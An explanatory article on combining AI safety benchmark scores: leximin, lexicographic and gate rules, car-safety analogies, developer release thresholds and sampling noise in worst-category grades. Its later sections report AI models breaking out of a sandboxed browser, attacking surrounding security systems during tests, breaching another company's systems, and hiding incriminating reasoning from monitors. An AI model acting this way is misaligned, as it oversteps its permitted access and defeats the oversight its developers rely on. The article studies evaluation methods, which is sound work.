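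Suppose one model has a violation rate of 6% in one category and zero in the other eleven, and another has a rate of 5.9% in all twelve. The lowest-grade rule and leximin both rank the second model as safer, even though with 1,000 prompts per category it would give 708 unsafe responses and the first would give 60. Leximin considers the other categories only when the worst results are exactly equal, so it breaks the tie between A and C but doesn't change the ranking here.

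Leximin also treats all categories alike. Welfare economics calls this condition anonymity: a person's name should not affect how much their welfare counts. The condition is hard to object to for people, but hazards can differ in severity. If P's rates for weapons and hate were swapped, so that it had 2% on weapons and 6% on hate, its result under leximin would be the same. An evaluator can build severity into the grades by setting stricter cut-offs for weapons, but this brings back the question of which grades in different categories are equally bad.

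Unlike the lowest-grade rule, leximin is vulnerable to double counting. P beats Q under leximin because its second-worst rate is 2% and Q's is 5%. If the designers split the weapons category into two halves with equal rates, P's results from worst to best become 6%, 6%, 2% and 1%, and Q's become 6%, 5%, 4% and 4%. Q now wins on the second-worst rate, although the split added no information about either model.

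### Putting the most severe hazard first

The lexicographic rule drops anonymity and starts with a fixed order of hazards. The evaluator has to say that weapons are more serious than self-harm, and self-harm more serious than hate, but not by how much. The evaluator also doesn't need to compare a rate on weapons with a rate on hate, because the rule only compares two models within the same category. Experts who agree on the order but not on weights could still use it.

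Lexicographic rules put no limit on how much a small difference in the first category can outweigh. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories. Model A gives 2 unsafe responses about weapons and 200 in every other category, 2,202 in all. Model B gives 3 about weapons and 2 in every other category, 25 in all. A lexicographic rule that compares weapons first ranks Model A as safer. Model B's one extra unsafe response about weapons, which could easily be due to chance, outweighs Model A's 2,178 extra unsafe responses in the other categories.

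The later categories rarely affect the ranking when the results are this fine-grained. Two models that both have a true unsafe-response rate of 3% on weapons would get the same number of unsafe responses on 1,000 independent prompts only about one time in twenty. The rest of the time, the weapons category alone would decide the ranking, and the other 11,000 responses from each model would make no difference.

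### Can one number express a severity order?

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no single real number can represent a lexicographic order on two or more continuous scales. Dean's lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof, which works for violation rates as follows.

Suppose a formula did turn each pair of weapons and self-harm rates into one score, with higher scores for safer models. At any given weapons rate, a model with a 1% self-harm rate must score higher than one with a 2% rate, so there is a gap between their scores. At a lower weapons rate, two models with these same self-harm rates must both score higher than both of the earlier ones, so the gap between them lies entirely above the first gap. Each possible weapons rate therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.

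Every gap on the number line contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each weapons rate would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 100 than there are fractions, even though both are infinite, so no such formula can exist.

The result doesn't stop anyone from publishing a lexicographic score for an actual benchmark, because a benchmark with a finite number of prompts has a finite number of possible results. As Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes, a consistent ranking of finitely many options can always be put on one numerical scale. With five grades, the method is to number them from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best and read a model's twelve grades as the digits of a number in base 5, starting with the most severe category:

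score = g₁ × 5¹¹ + g₂ × 5¹⁰ + … + g₁₁ × 5 + g₁₂

A model with a 3 on weapons and a 0 in every other category scores 146,484,375. That is one point more than a model with a 2 on weapons and a 4 in every other category, so the first model ranks higher, as the lexicographic rule requires.

This formula is a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on weapons, 16% on the next category, 3.2% on the one after that, and so on down to less than two millionths of one percent on the last. The weight on weapons has to be more than four times the combined weight of the other categories, because a one-grade difference there has to outweigh a four-grade difference in every other category. An evaluator who chose the lexicographic rule to avoid setting weights has in effect set very steep ones. With 1,000 prompts in each category and no grades, each weight would have to be about 1,000 times the next.

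A lexicographic rule is less extreme when it compares grades instead of exact rates. Models with 2 and 3 unsafe responses per 1,000 on weapons would often get the same grade, and the rule would then compare them on the next category. But two models that differ by only one response may still get different grades if they fall on either side of a cut-off.

### What if close results counted as ties?

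The obvious repair is to add a tolerance and treat two results as tied unless they differ by more than a fixed amount. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer chooses the more experienced of two applicants unless their IQ scores differ by more than three points. Tversky thought the rule was particularly appealing when information about the most important dimension is noisy, as violation rates are.

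The trouble starts when there are three options. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and three models have these violation rates:

| Model | Weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0% | 9% |
| Y | 1.8% | 6% |
| Z | 2.6% | 3% |

X and Y differ by only 0.8 points on weapons, so they tie there, and Y wins on self-harm. Y and Z also differ by 0.8 points on weapons, and Z wins on self-harm. But X and Z differ by 1.6 points on weapons, so X wins there. Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, so no model ranks as safest.

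A buyer who compares the models two at a time will choose a different one depending on which pair they compare first. If they compare X with Y and then the winner with Z, they choose Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

The same flaw could cause more harm if a developer used the rule to approve upgrades. Suppose each new version raises the weapons rate by 0.9 points and lowers the self-harm rate by 0.1. Every version counts as safer than the one before it. After ten upgrades, a model that began at 1% on weapons and 9% on self-harm would have rates of 10% and 8%.

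People may not notice when they apply such a rule. Tversky offered students pairs of gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Six of the eight students chose in cycles, mostly going by the prize when the chances were close and by the chances when they were far apart. Tversky had selected these eight because their earlier choices fitted this pattern. Afterward the students said they were almost certain that their preferences were consistent. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined these data along with more than 20 other studies and argued that there is no clear evidence of such inconsistency. The cycle among X, Y and Z follows from the rule whether or not people actually choose this way.

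Fixed grade bands avoid the cycle, because two models in the same band as a third are also in the same band as each other. But they don't treat all close results as ties. With bands one point wide, 1.9% can tie with 1.0% but not with 2.1%, which is closer. No consistent ranking on a continuous scale can treat all close results as ties without making every model tie. If every pair within one point tied, and ties carried over from one pair to the next, a chain of small steps would connect 0% to 100%.

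### Does any AI safety grade use a strict severity order?

Searches of recent research papers found no AI safety grade that uses a strict lexicographic order, though they didn't cover news reports or company websites. Some benchmarks prioritize safety in a more limited way.

*SLBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow the logic of their instructions, labels a run as a violation if there is any sign of one, even if the agent also did something right. Six of the 16 runs examined contained both kinds of evidence. Giving priority to the signs of safe behavior would have cut the measured rate of unsafe runs from 37.5% to 18.8%. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark of clinical questions, scores an answer zero if it contains any critical error. Both rules apply to a single run or answer and don't rank hazard categories.

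*ADMITBench* (2026) comes closer. It evaluates language models' advice on running industrial plants. Advice that fails any hard gate gets no overall score, and the rest gets a weighted sum of five further scores, with the largest weight, 30%, on physical consequences. This works like a two-step lexicographic rule in which the first step is pass/fail and the second is an ordinary average.

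## How do pass/fail gates work, and who uses them to decide releases?

A gate passes or fails a model by comparing its violation rate with a limit. An evaluator using gates has to decide which hazard categories get a limit and what happens to a model that exceeds one. The table applies several versions of these rules to the same three invented models, with a limit of 5%. Model A has a violation rate of 20% on weapons and 0.2% elsewhere, Model B has 3% in every category, and Model C has 20% in every category.

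| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score, no gate | 98.15 | 97 | 80 |
| Limit in every category | Fail (misses 1 of 12) | Pass | Fail (misses 12 of 12) |
| Limit on weapons only | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gate, then rank by average | Unranked | 97, first | Unranked |
| Average, capped at 85 after a failed gate | 85 | 97 | 80 |

If every category has a limit, a model must meet all twelve to pass. The verdict doesn't depend on how many it misses, so A and C both fail. With a limit of 2% instead of 5%, B would fail just as A does, although B would miss every limit and A only one.

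An evaluator can instead set limits only for the most severe hazards. The results for A and B stay the same as long as weapons is one of them. But if A's 20% were on defamation and only weapons and self-harm had limits, A would pass. That is the right outcome for someone who thinks a poor record on defamation is tolerable, but developers may neglect the categories without limits.

Ranking the models that pass by their average violation rate deals with part of this problem, because results in every category count again after the gate. In the example, only B passes, so it ranks first by default. Suppose A's developer then cuts its violation rate on weapons to exactly 5%. A now passes and ranks first, because its average is 0.6% and B's is 3%. B is still safer on weapons, but once a model is within the limit, better results in other categories can offset its weakest one.

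Under a cap, a model that fails any gate stays in the ranking but gets either its average safety score or the cap, whichever is lower. With a cap of 85, A drops from 98.15 to 85 and C keeps its 80, so A still ranks as safer than C.

If the cap is too high, a failing model can still outrank a passing one. A cap of 98, for example, would leave Model A ahead of Model B. If every category has a failure-rate limit of 5%, no passing model can average below 95, so any cap below 95 ranks all the passing models above all the failing ones. If only weapons has a limit, a model could pass with a 5% failure rate on weapons and 100% in every other category, for an average safety score of 7.9. Few evaluators would want a cap low enough to rank Model A below such a model.

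### Minimum scores in car safety

Euro NCAP, the European program that tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, combines several of these rules. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages, each scored out of 100: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs at least 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one. The thresholds are lower for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027.

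*Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that a car's final rating depends on its lowest-performing stage, which the protocol calls the "worst score principle". This is a lowest-grade rule rather than an average with a cap. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, with half the weight on crash protection, but uses it only to rank cars for its annual Best in Class awards.

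Suppose one car scores 90 in the first three stages and 55 for post-crash safety, while another scores 80 in all four. The first has the higher weighted average, 86.5 against 80, but it gets only two stars, while the second is eligible for five.

In addition to these minimums, the protocol caps a car at four stars if any body region of a crash-test dummy is rated red, the worst color, even if the car has enough points for five. A car must also score at least 10 out of 20 for how gently it strikes pedestrians and cyclists before it can earn points for avoiding frontal collisions with them. Euro NCAP's reason is that the two kinds of protection work better together than separately.

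The current scheme also allows a little compensation, since up to five surplus points can move between neighboring stages among the first three. A car with 85 for crash avoidance and 76 for crash protection can therefore still qualify for five stars. Euro NCAP introduced this rule mainly to make the rating more mathematically stable, and partly because technologies in neighboring stages can address similar crashes. The second reason could also apply to two closely related hazards in a safety benchmark, but it would be hard to extend to weapons and defamation.

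### Where the limit comes from

A fixed percentage is the simplest limit. It is easy to understand and doesn't change when new models appear, but whether a model meets it depends on how hard the prompts are. A model might meet a 5% limit with a 3% failure rate on easy prompts, then exceed it with an 8% rate on harder ones.

A limit relative to a reference model allows for some of that difference. Under a rule like AILuminate's, which gives its lowest grade at three times the reference rate, B's 3% on weapons would fail if the reference rate were 1% and pass if it were 2%. The evaluator can also tighten or loosen the limit by choosing a new reference model. If all current models are dangerous in some category, a model can do better than the reference and still be dangerous.

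The third approach starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, and how. Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts and the evaluator will accept a probability r that at least one succeeds. The limit on the violation rate is then

L = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n)

If the acceptable probability is 1%, the limit is about 0.01% for 100 attempts and about 0.1% for ten. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts per category is too small to confirm that a model meets the 0.01% limit. Other industries set even lower limits for their worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

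Developers can also use a threat model to set a limit on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes the capabilities that would make such harm meaningfully more likely. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have such a capability. Those scores aren't decisive on their own, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, also weighs other evidence.

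### One response can decide the verdict

With 1,000 prompts about weapons, a limit of 5% allows 50 unsafe responses. If the evaluator ranks passing models by their average, a version of Model A with 50 unsafe responses about weapons comes first, while a version with 51 fails. A second run of the same test could easily reverse the result. A gate also treats 51 unsafe responses the same as 1,000.

This affects what developers have reason to fix. A developer whose model gives 51 unsafe responses can pass the gate by removing one, but then has no incentive from the gate to remove more. Model A gives 200, so its developer gets no credit until 150 are gone, and might not start if time is short.

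A defender of gates can reply that any yes-or-no decision has such a jump. If a buyer accepts models with an average of up to 3%, the buyer also rejects a model with 3.01%. But gates set a separate cutoff for each category, so a model has more ways to fail narrowly.

With a cap, the version of A with 51 unsafe responses would drop from 99.4 to 85 instead of being removed from the ranking. Euro NCAP's compensation rule also softens the effect of narrowly missing a threshold. Its protocol rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 becomes 79, one point short of five stars, but a surplus in a neighboring stage can make up the missing point.

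### Two research designs from 2026

*ADMITBench*, the framework for testing advice about running industrial plants, gates first and then scores. Its five hard gates check that the record of the advice is complete, that it relies on valid evidence, that it recognizes the hazard, that the proposed action is permitted, and that the physical consequences are acceptable. If the advice passes them all, its score is

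0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

The first four terms measure how well the advice did on evidence, hazard, permission and consequences, and the fifth measures its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1.

Advice that fails a gate gets no score instead of a zero, which matters when someone averages over several cases. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine cases and fails a gate on the tenth. Counting the failure as zero gives an average of 0.81, so good advice elsewhere offsets the dangerous advice and the system beats one that scores 0.8 on all ten and never fails. Leaving the failure out raises the average further, to 0.9. The score therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the number of failures. *ADMITBench* recommends reporting failures at each gate and treats the score as secondary.

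The framework's gates also accept waiting, checking or referring the decision to someone else as valid actions, since these may be right when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority to act. The white paper reports no results for any model, and the same project wrote both of the plant descriptions it uses. The paper explains how to build such a gate, but doesn't yet show that systems that pass are safer in practice.

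*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools, and uses a different design. Its overall score is the average of three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and E(severity | violation) is the average severity in those tasks. Severity is scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

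The paper keeps safety separate from its other three dimensions so that an average can't hide rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of those three. If safety were averaged in with equal weight, a drop in its score from 0.99 to 0.90 would lower the average only from 0.848 to 0.825. The paper describes any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, though its main text sets no numerical limit.

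Very different agents can get the same safety score, just as they can get the same expected harm in *FUSE*. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks both score 0.99, so a gate on this score would pass both or fail both. The paper also reports the frequency and severity of violations separately, and an evaluator worried about catastrophes could set a limit on high-severity violations alone. Testing that limit would take far more data, because the paper's customer-service benchmark has only 26 tasks, each run five times.

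### How developers decide on releases

AI developers set separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities for each hazard. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping people with basic training create known biological threats. A model at the Critical level could create a new route to severe harm, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

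The High level requires safeguards against severe harm before release, and the Critical level also requires them during development. The requirements apply separately to each hazard, so a low level in biology does not relax the cybersecurity requirements.

Some pass/fail gates cover only severe hazards. OpenAI's list, for example, includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria, and now handles it under other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So even within one company, the list of hazards with thresholds depends on the document.

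OpenAI used to publish an overall risk level too. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's testing and risks, OpenAI set the overall level at the highest risk in any category, which is the lowest-grade rule applied to risk levels. The model was borderline medium on persuasion and low on everything else, so its overall risk was medium. The 2025 framework dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in OpenAI's decisions.

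Anthropic also reports its thresholds separately. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, places the model above CB-1, the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but below CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

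Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

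When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI judged that they were and released the model. One reason was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Because this restriction was about cybersecurity, good results on other hazards could not have removed it. But a single pass/fail result would not show that OpenAI restricted the capability and not the whole model.

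The decision also involved more judgment than a simple pass/fail check. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28 after introducing new safety and security requirements. Outsiders could use a published score to check whether a model met a 5% limit, but they can't determine that way whether these safeguards were sufficient.

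### Capability is not behavior

OpenAI's thresholds are mostly about what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. OpenAI tests for this with a version of the model that almost never refuses. Safety benchmarks usually test the model with its refusals in place, and their violation rates measure how it behaves.

A model can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability and still behave well. Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model, but OpenAI also described it as its most aligned, meaning the most likely to act as its developers intend. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent evaluation.

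The same distinction could reverse the verdicts on Models A and B. If A is weak in chemistry, it could stay below the High threshold with a violation rate of 20%, because its unsafe responses about weapons may be useless to an attacker. If B has expert-level ability in chemistry, it could reach the threshold with a rate of 3%, or even zero. Treating a capability level as a safety grade would penalize B for that ability, however safe its responses are.

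Behavior can still affect a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. The overview reports that Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misaligned behavior in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra had become harder to monitor because it was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI did not combine these findings into one number.

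OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. As an example, it cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

In these reviews, strength at one stage can't make up for weakness at another, but it partly can within a stage. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and monitoring, and asks whether they are sufficient together. During training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. A strong layer can therefore make up for a weak one, which is reasonable if the layers fail independently but less so if one flaw could defeat several at once.

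### Who can change the limit?

A limit offers little protection if a developer can change it when a model is about to fail. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

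Anthropic replies that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, since holding back a model prevents less harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one without safeguards. But the developer making this argument also judges how dangerous its rivals are. If every developer makes the same exception, each can cite the others and none has to pause.

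OpenAI wrote a narrower exception into its 2025 framework, before it had a Critical model. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

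OpenAI is also changing its framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

Developers can revise a rule for reasons other than weakening it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists plans for periodic updates among the features that developers' policies share. When it announced the rewrite, OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory during training of its most capable models. The monitoring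 requires about 20% more computing power.

The objection is therefore mainly about who approves revisions and when. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI has said that outside organizations will help revise the framework. Euro NCAP changes its limits too, but carmakers don't decide which ones apply to their own cars. They can also see in advance, from its protocol, that five stars will require 80 points for crash avoidance in 2027, up from 70 in 2026.

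## How noisy is the lowest grade when there are many small categories?

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts someone could write about a hazard. A model that would respond unsafely to 2% of all possible prompts about weapons might give five unsafe responses to the 100 weapons prompts in the test, or none. The model's true rate is its rate of unsafe responses over all possible prompts, and its observed rate is its rate in the test.

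In an average, good luck in some categories tends to cancel bad luck in others. But the lowest-grade rule keeps only the category with the highest observed rate. When several categories have similar true rates, that category is usually the one where the model was unluckiest. The worst observed rate is therefore higher, on average, than the worst true rate.

### A model with the same true rate everywhere

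Suppose a model has a true violation rate of p in each of K categories, and the benchmark has n prompts in each. If the responses are independent, the number of unsafe ones in a category, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Adding these probabilities from 0 up to x gives F(x), the chance that one category has at most x unsafe responses. The worst category has at most x only if every category does, so for independent categories

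P(worst ≤ x) = F(x)ᴷ

The expected number of unsafe responses in the worst category is the sum of 1 − F(x)ᴷ over x from 0 to n − 1. Dividing by n gives the expected rate.

If a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 2% in each of 12 categories, and each category has 100 prompts, the chance of five or fewer unsafe responses in a single category is 98.45%. The chance of this in all 12 categories is 0.9845^12, or about 83%, so the model has about a 17% chance of exceeding a 5% limit in at least one. The table compares this with other ways of dividing a benchmark.

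| Categories × prompts in each | Expected worst rate | Standard deviation of the worst rate | Chance of exceeding 5% somewhere | Standard error of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 100 | 4.5% | 1.1 points | 17% | 0.40 points |
| 60 × 20 | 11.8% | 3.0 points | 97.5% | 0.40 points |
| 60 × 100 | 5.8% | 1.0 points | 61% | 0.18 points |
| 12 × 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.3 points | Practically 0 | 0.13 points |

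The first two benchmarks both have 1,200 prompts, so their pooled rates are equally precise. But dividing the prompts into 60 categories instead of 12 turns a probable pass into an almost certain false fail. With 20 prompts per category, one unsafe response is a rate of 5%, and a second raises it to 10%, which is over the limit. Each of the 60 categories has a 6% chance of two or more unsafe responses, and one such category is enough to fail the model.

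The third row has 100 prompts in each category, like the first, but five times as many categories. The chance of a false fail rises from 17% to 61%, even though the benchmark has more prompts in total. With 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, the worst rate is still about 0.8 percentage points too high on average, but that is too little to matter for a 5% limit.

A normal approximation shows how the number and size of categories each contribute:

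expected worst rate ≈ p + a × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error of one category's rate. The multiplier a is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 categories and 2.32 for 60. Making the categories five times smaller multiplies the standard error by 2.2, while having five times as many multiplies a by only 1.4. In this example, the smaller size of the categories therefore distorts the lowest grade more than their larger number does.

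The approximation gives 2.7% for 12 categories of 1,000 responses each and 4.3% for 12 categories of 100, both close to the exact figures. For 60 categories of 20, it gives 9.3%, well below the exact 11.8%. The expected number of unsafe responses in a category of 20 is 0.4, so the distribution is far from a symmetrical bell curve.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets for testing whether models work equally well across groups, uses a simpler multiplier, √(2 log K). This multiplier is accurate only when K is very large. For 12 categories, it is 2.23 instead of 1.63, which would put the expected worst rate at 5.1%.

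### False fails and false passes

Model B has a true rate of 3% in all twelve categories, so it should pass a 5% gate on each. It would fail at least one category only about 0.3% of the time with 1,000 prompts per category, but about 64% of the time with 100. With 100 prompts, a rule meant to favor Model B over Model A would therefore usually reject both.

Grading against a reference model doesn't remove this noise. Suppose, as in AILuminate, the lowest grade starts at three times the reference model's rate of unsafe responses. If that rate is exactly 2% in each of 12 categories of 100 prompts, an equally safe model would have a 17% chance of getting the lowest grade in at least one category, and therefore overall. Any error in measuring the reference rate would add more noise.

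Small categories also make false passes more likely. A model whose true rate on weapons is 8% has an 18% chance of meeting a 5% limit on 100 prompts and a 52% chance on 20. In a benchmark with 60 categories of 20 prompts each, the same model would almost certainly fail overall, but often only because of bad luck in categories where its true rate is 2%. The developer would then try to fix the wrong category, even though the overall verdict was correct.

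### When the true rates differ

Selection matters much less when one category is clearly the worst. Model A's true rate is 20% on weapons and 0.2% elsewhere, so even with 100 prompts per category, weapons would almost always come out worst. Its observed rate would have a standard error of 4 points but would be about as likely to be too low as too high.

Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse because it usually arises when people pick the best of several options. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is especially strong when many competitors are close. Its method for correcting the bias approaches an ordinary, uncorrected calculation as the winner's lead grows.

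Most models will probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one category has a true rate of 4%, the other eleven have 2%, and each has 100 prompts. The expected worst observed rate is 5.1%, which is 1.1 points above the true worst rate. But the category with the worst observed rate is often not the one with the worst true rate. Its true rate is 2.8% on average, so its observed rate is an average of 2.3 points too high.

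*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after an experiment, separates these two kinds of error. It argues that the term "winner's curse" doesn't identify a single goal and that the right correction depends on the decision. In safety grading, a buyer who wants to know how bad the model's worst category is should care about the 1.1-point error, while a developer about to spend money on the category that looks worst should care about the 2.3-point error.

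### Why the worst category changes on a retest

In the last example, the category with a true rate of 4% is twice as bad as any other. Yet it alone has the highest observed rate in only 32% of tests, and it ties for the highest in another 17%. In the remaining half, some other category looks worse. With 1,000 prompts per category, the 4% category alone would have the highest observed rate in more than 95% of tests.

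If all twelve categories have the same true rate, the worst one on the first test has about a one in twelve chance of being the worst on a second test with new prompts. At a true rate of 2%, its expected measured rate falls from 4.5% to 2%, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who worked on that category between the tests could easily take credit for the improvement. The overall grade would probably be no better, because another category would score worst by chance.

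Reusing the same prompts can hide this instability. If the model gives nearly the same responses each time, the same category will keep coming out worst, but only because every test uses the same chance selection of prompts.

### When errors are correlated

The 17% figure assumes that errors in different categories are independent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all twelve categories would exceed the limit together or not at all, so the chance of a false fail would be the same as for one category, about 1.5%. Partial positive correlation generally gives a figure in between.

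Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, studied a similar rule for schools. California paid awards to schools whose test scores had improved enough, but each sufficiently large racial, ethnic or low-income subgroup also had to meet its own target. Among schools with white, African American and Latino subgroups, 83%, 87% and 90% of the respective subgroups met their targets. If the results had been independent, 65% of these schools would have passed on all three. If they had overlapped as much as possible, 83% would have. The actual figure was 69%, so correlation between the subgroups' results raised the pass rate by only four percentage points.

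As a result, schools with more subgroups had a harder test to pass. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with one subgroup won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more, even though the more diverse schools had improved slightly more overall (36.0 points, against 33.4). A school with an 82% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four 45% of the time, which is close to the observed 47%. Kane and Staiger compare the rule to making a school flip a coin for every subgroup and rewarding it only if every flip comes up heads. They also found no sign that such rules had raised the scores of the minority students they were meant to help.

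School subgroups differ from hazard categories, and schools with different numbers of subgroups may differ in other ways. But when designers write separate prompts for each hazard, luck in the choice of prompts is probably largely independent across categories too. That luck is more likely to be correlated if the test uses the same disguise, such as a role-playing story, for prompts in every category.

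Correlation between queries in the same category makes the lowest grade noisier. The 9,415 queries that Yang and colleagues used came from only 269 specific risks, with 35 versions of each. A model that handles one version unsafely may be more likely to handle the others unsafely too, so 35 versions provide less information than 35 unrelated queries.

With m versions of each risk and an average correlation of ρ between the results, the variance of the rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. If the correlation were 0.1, this factor would be 4.4, and the 9,415 queries would give as much information as about 2,140 independent ones. The rate for a category with many correlated queries can therefore be as noisy as the rate for one with far fewer independent queries.

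### When the judge makes more mistakes in some categories

Using more prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't correct bias in the software that labels the responses. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 2% in all twelve categories, and the software catches every unsafe one. It also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses in eleven categories and 4% in the twelfth. The expected observed rate is then about 3% in the first eleven and 5.9% in the twelfth.

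The twelfth category has a 55% chance of exceeding a 5% limit with 100 prompts and an 88% chance with 1,000. Both tests measure the wrong rate, though the larger one measures it more precisely.

Actual judges can make far more mistakes than this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models on prompts designed to get around their refusals, reports that its judge labeled 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. If those error rates applied to a category with a true rate of 2%, the expected observed rate would be

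0.02 × 0.836 + 0.98 × 0.379 = 38.8%

and almost all of the flagged responses would be safe. The benchmark's designers say that such responses are harder to judge than replies to ordinary prompts, so these error rates may not hold elsewhere. They also grade each model relative to a reference model with the same judge, which absorbs part of the error. They warn, however, that errors may vary across hazards, attacks and models, and so may not cancel evenly.

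An overall comparison of judges can miss differences in how they grade particular categories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests language models that look up documents before answering, had three automated judges label the responses. Averaged over all models and conditions, they flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses as unsafe, but each was more sensitive than the others to some kinds of harm. For two of the three pairs of judges, agreement on individual responses was only 0.47 and 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the judge could therefore change which category scores worst, even if the overall rate barely changes.

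### Why ordinary error bars fail near a tie

Publishing the lowest score with an error bar can go wrong, and *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) shows why. The paper studies a score that combines measures of a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness, and applies it to two models that predict whether loan applicants are good credit risks, using 300 test cases. It mainly studies averages, but it also examines the case where the overall score is the lowest of the three.

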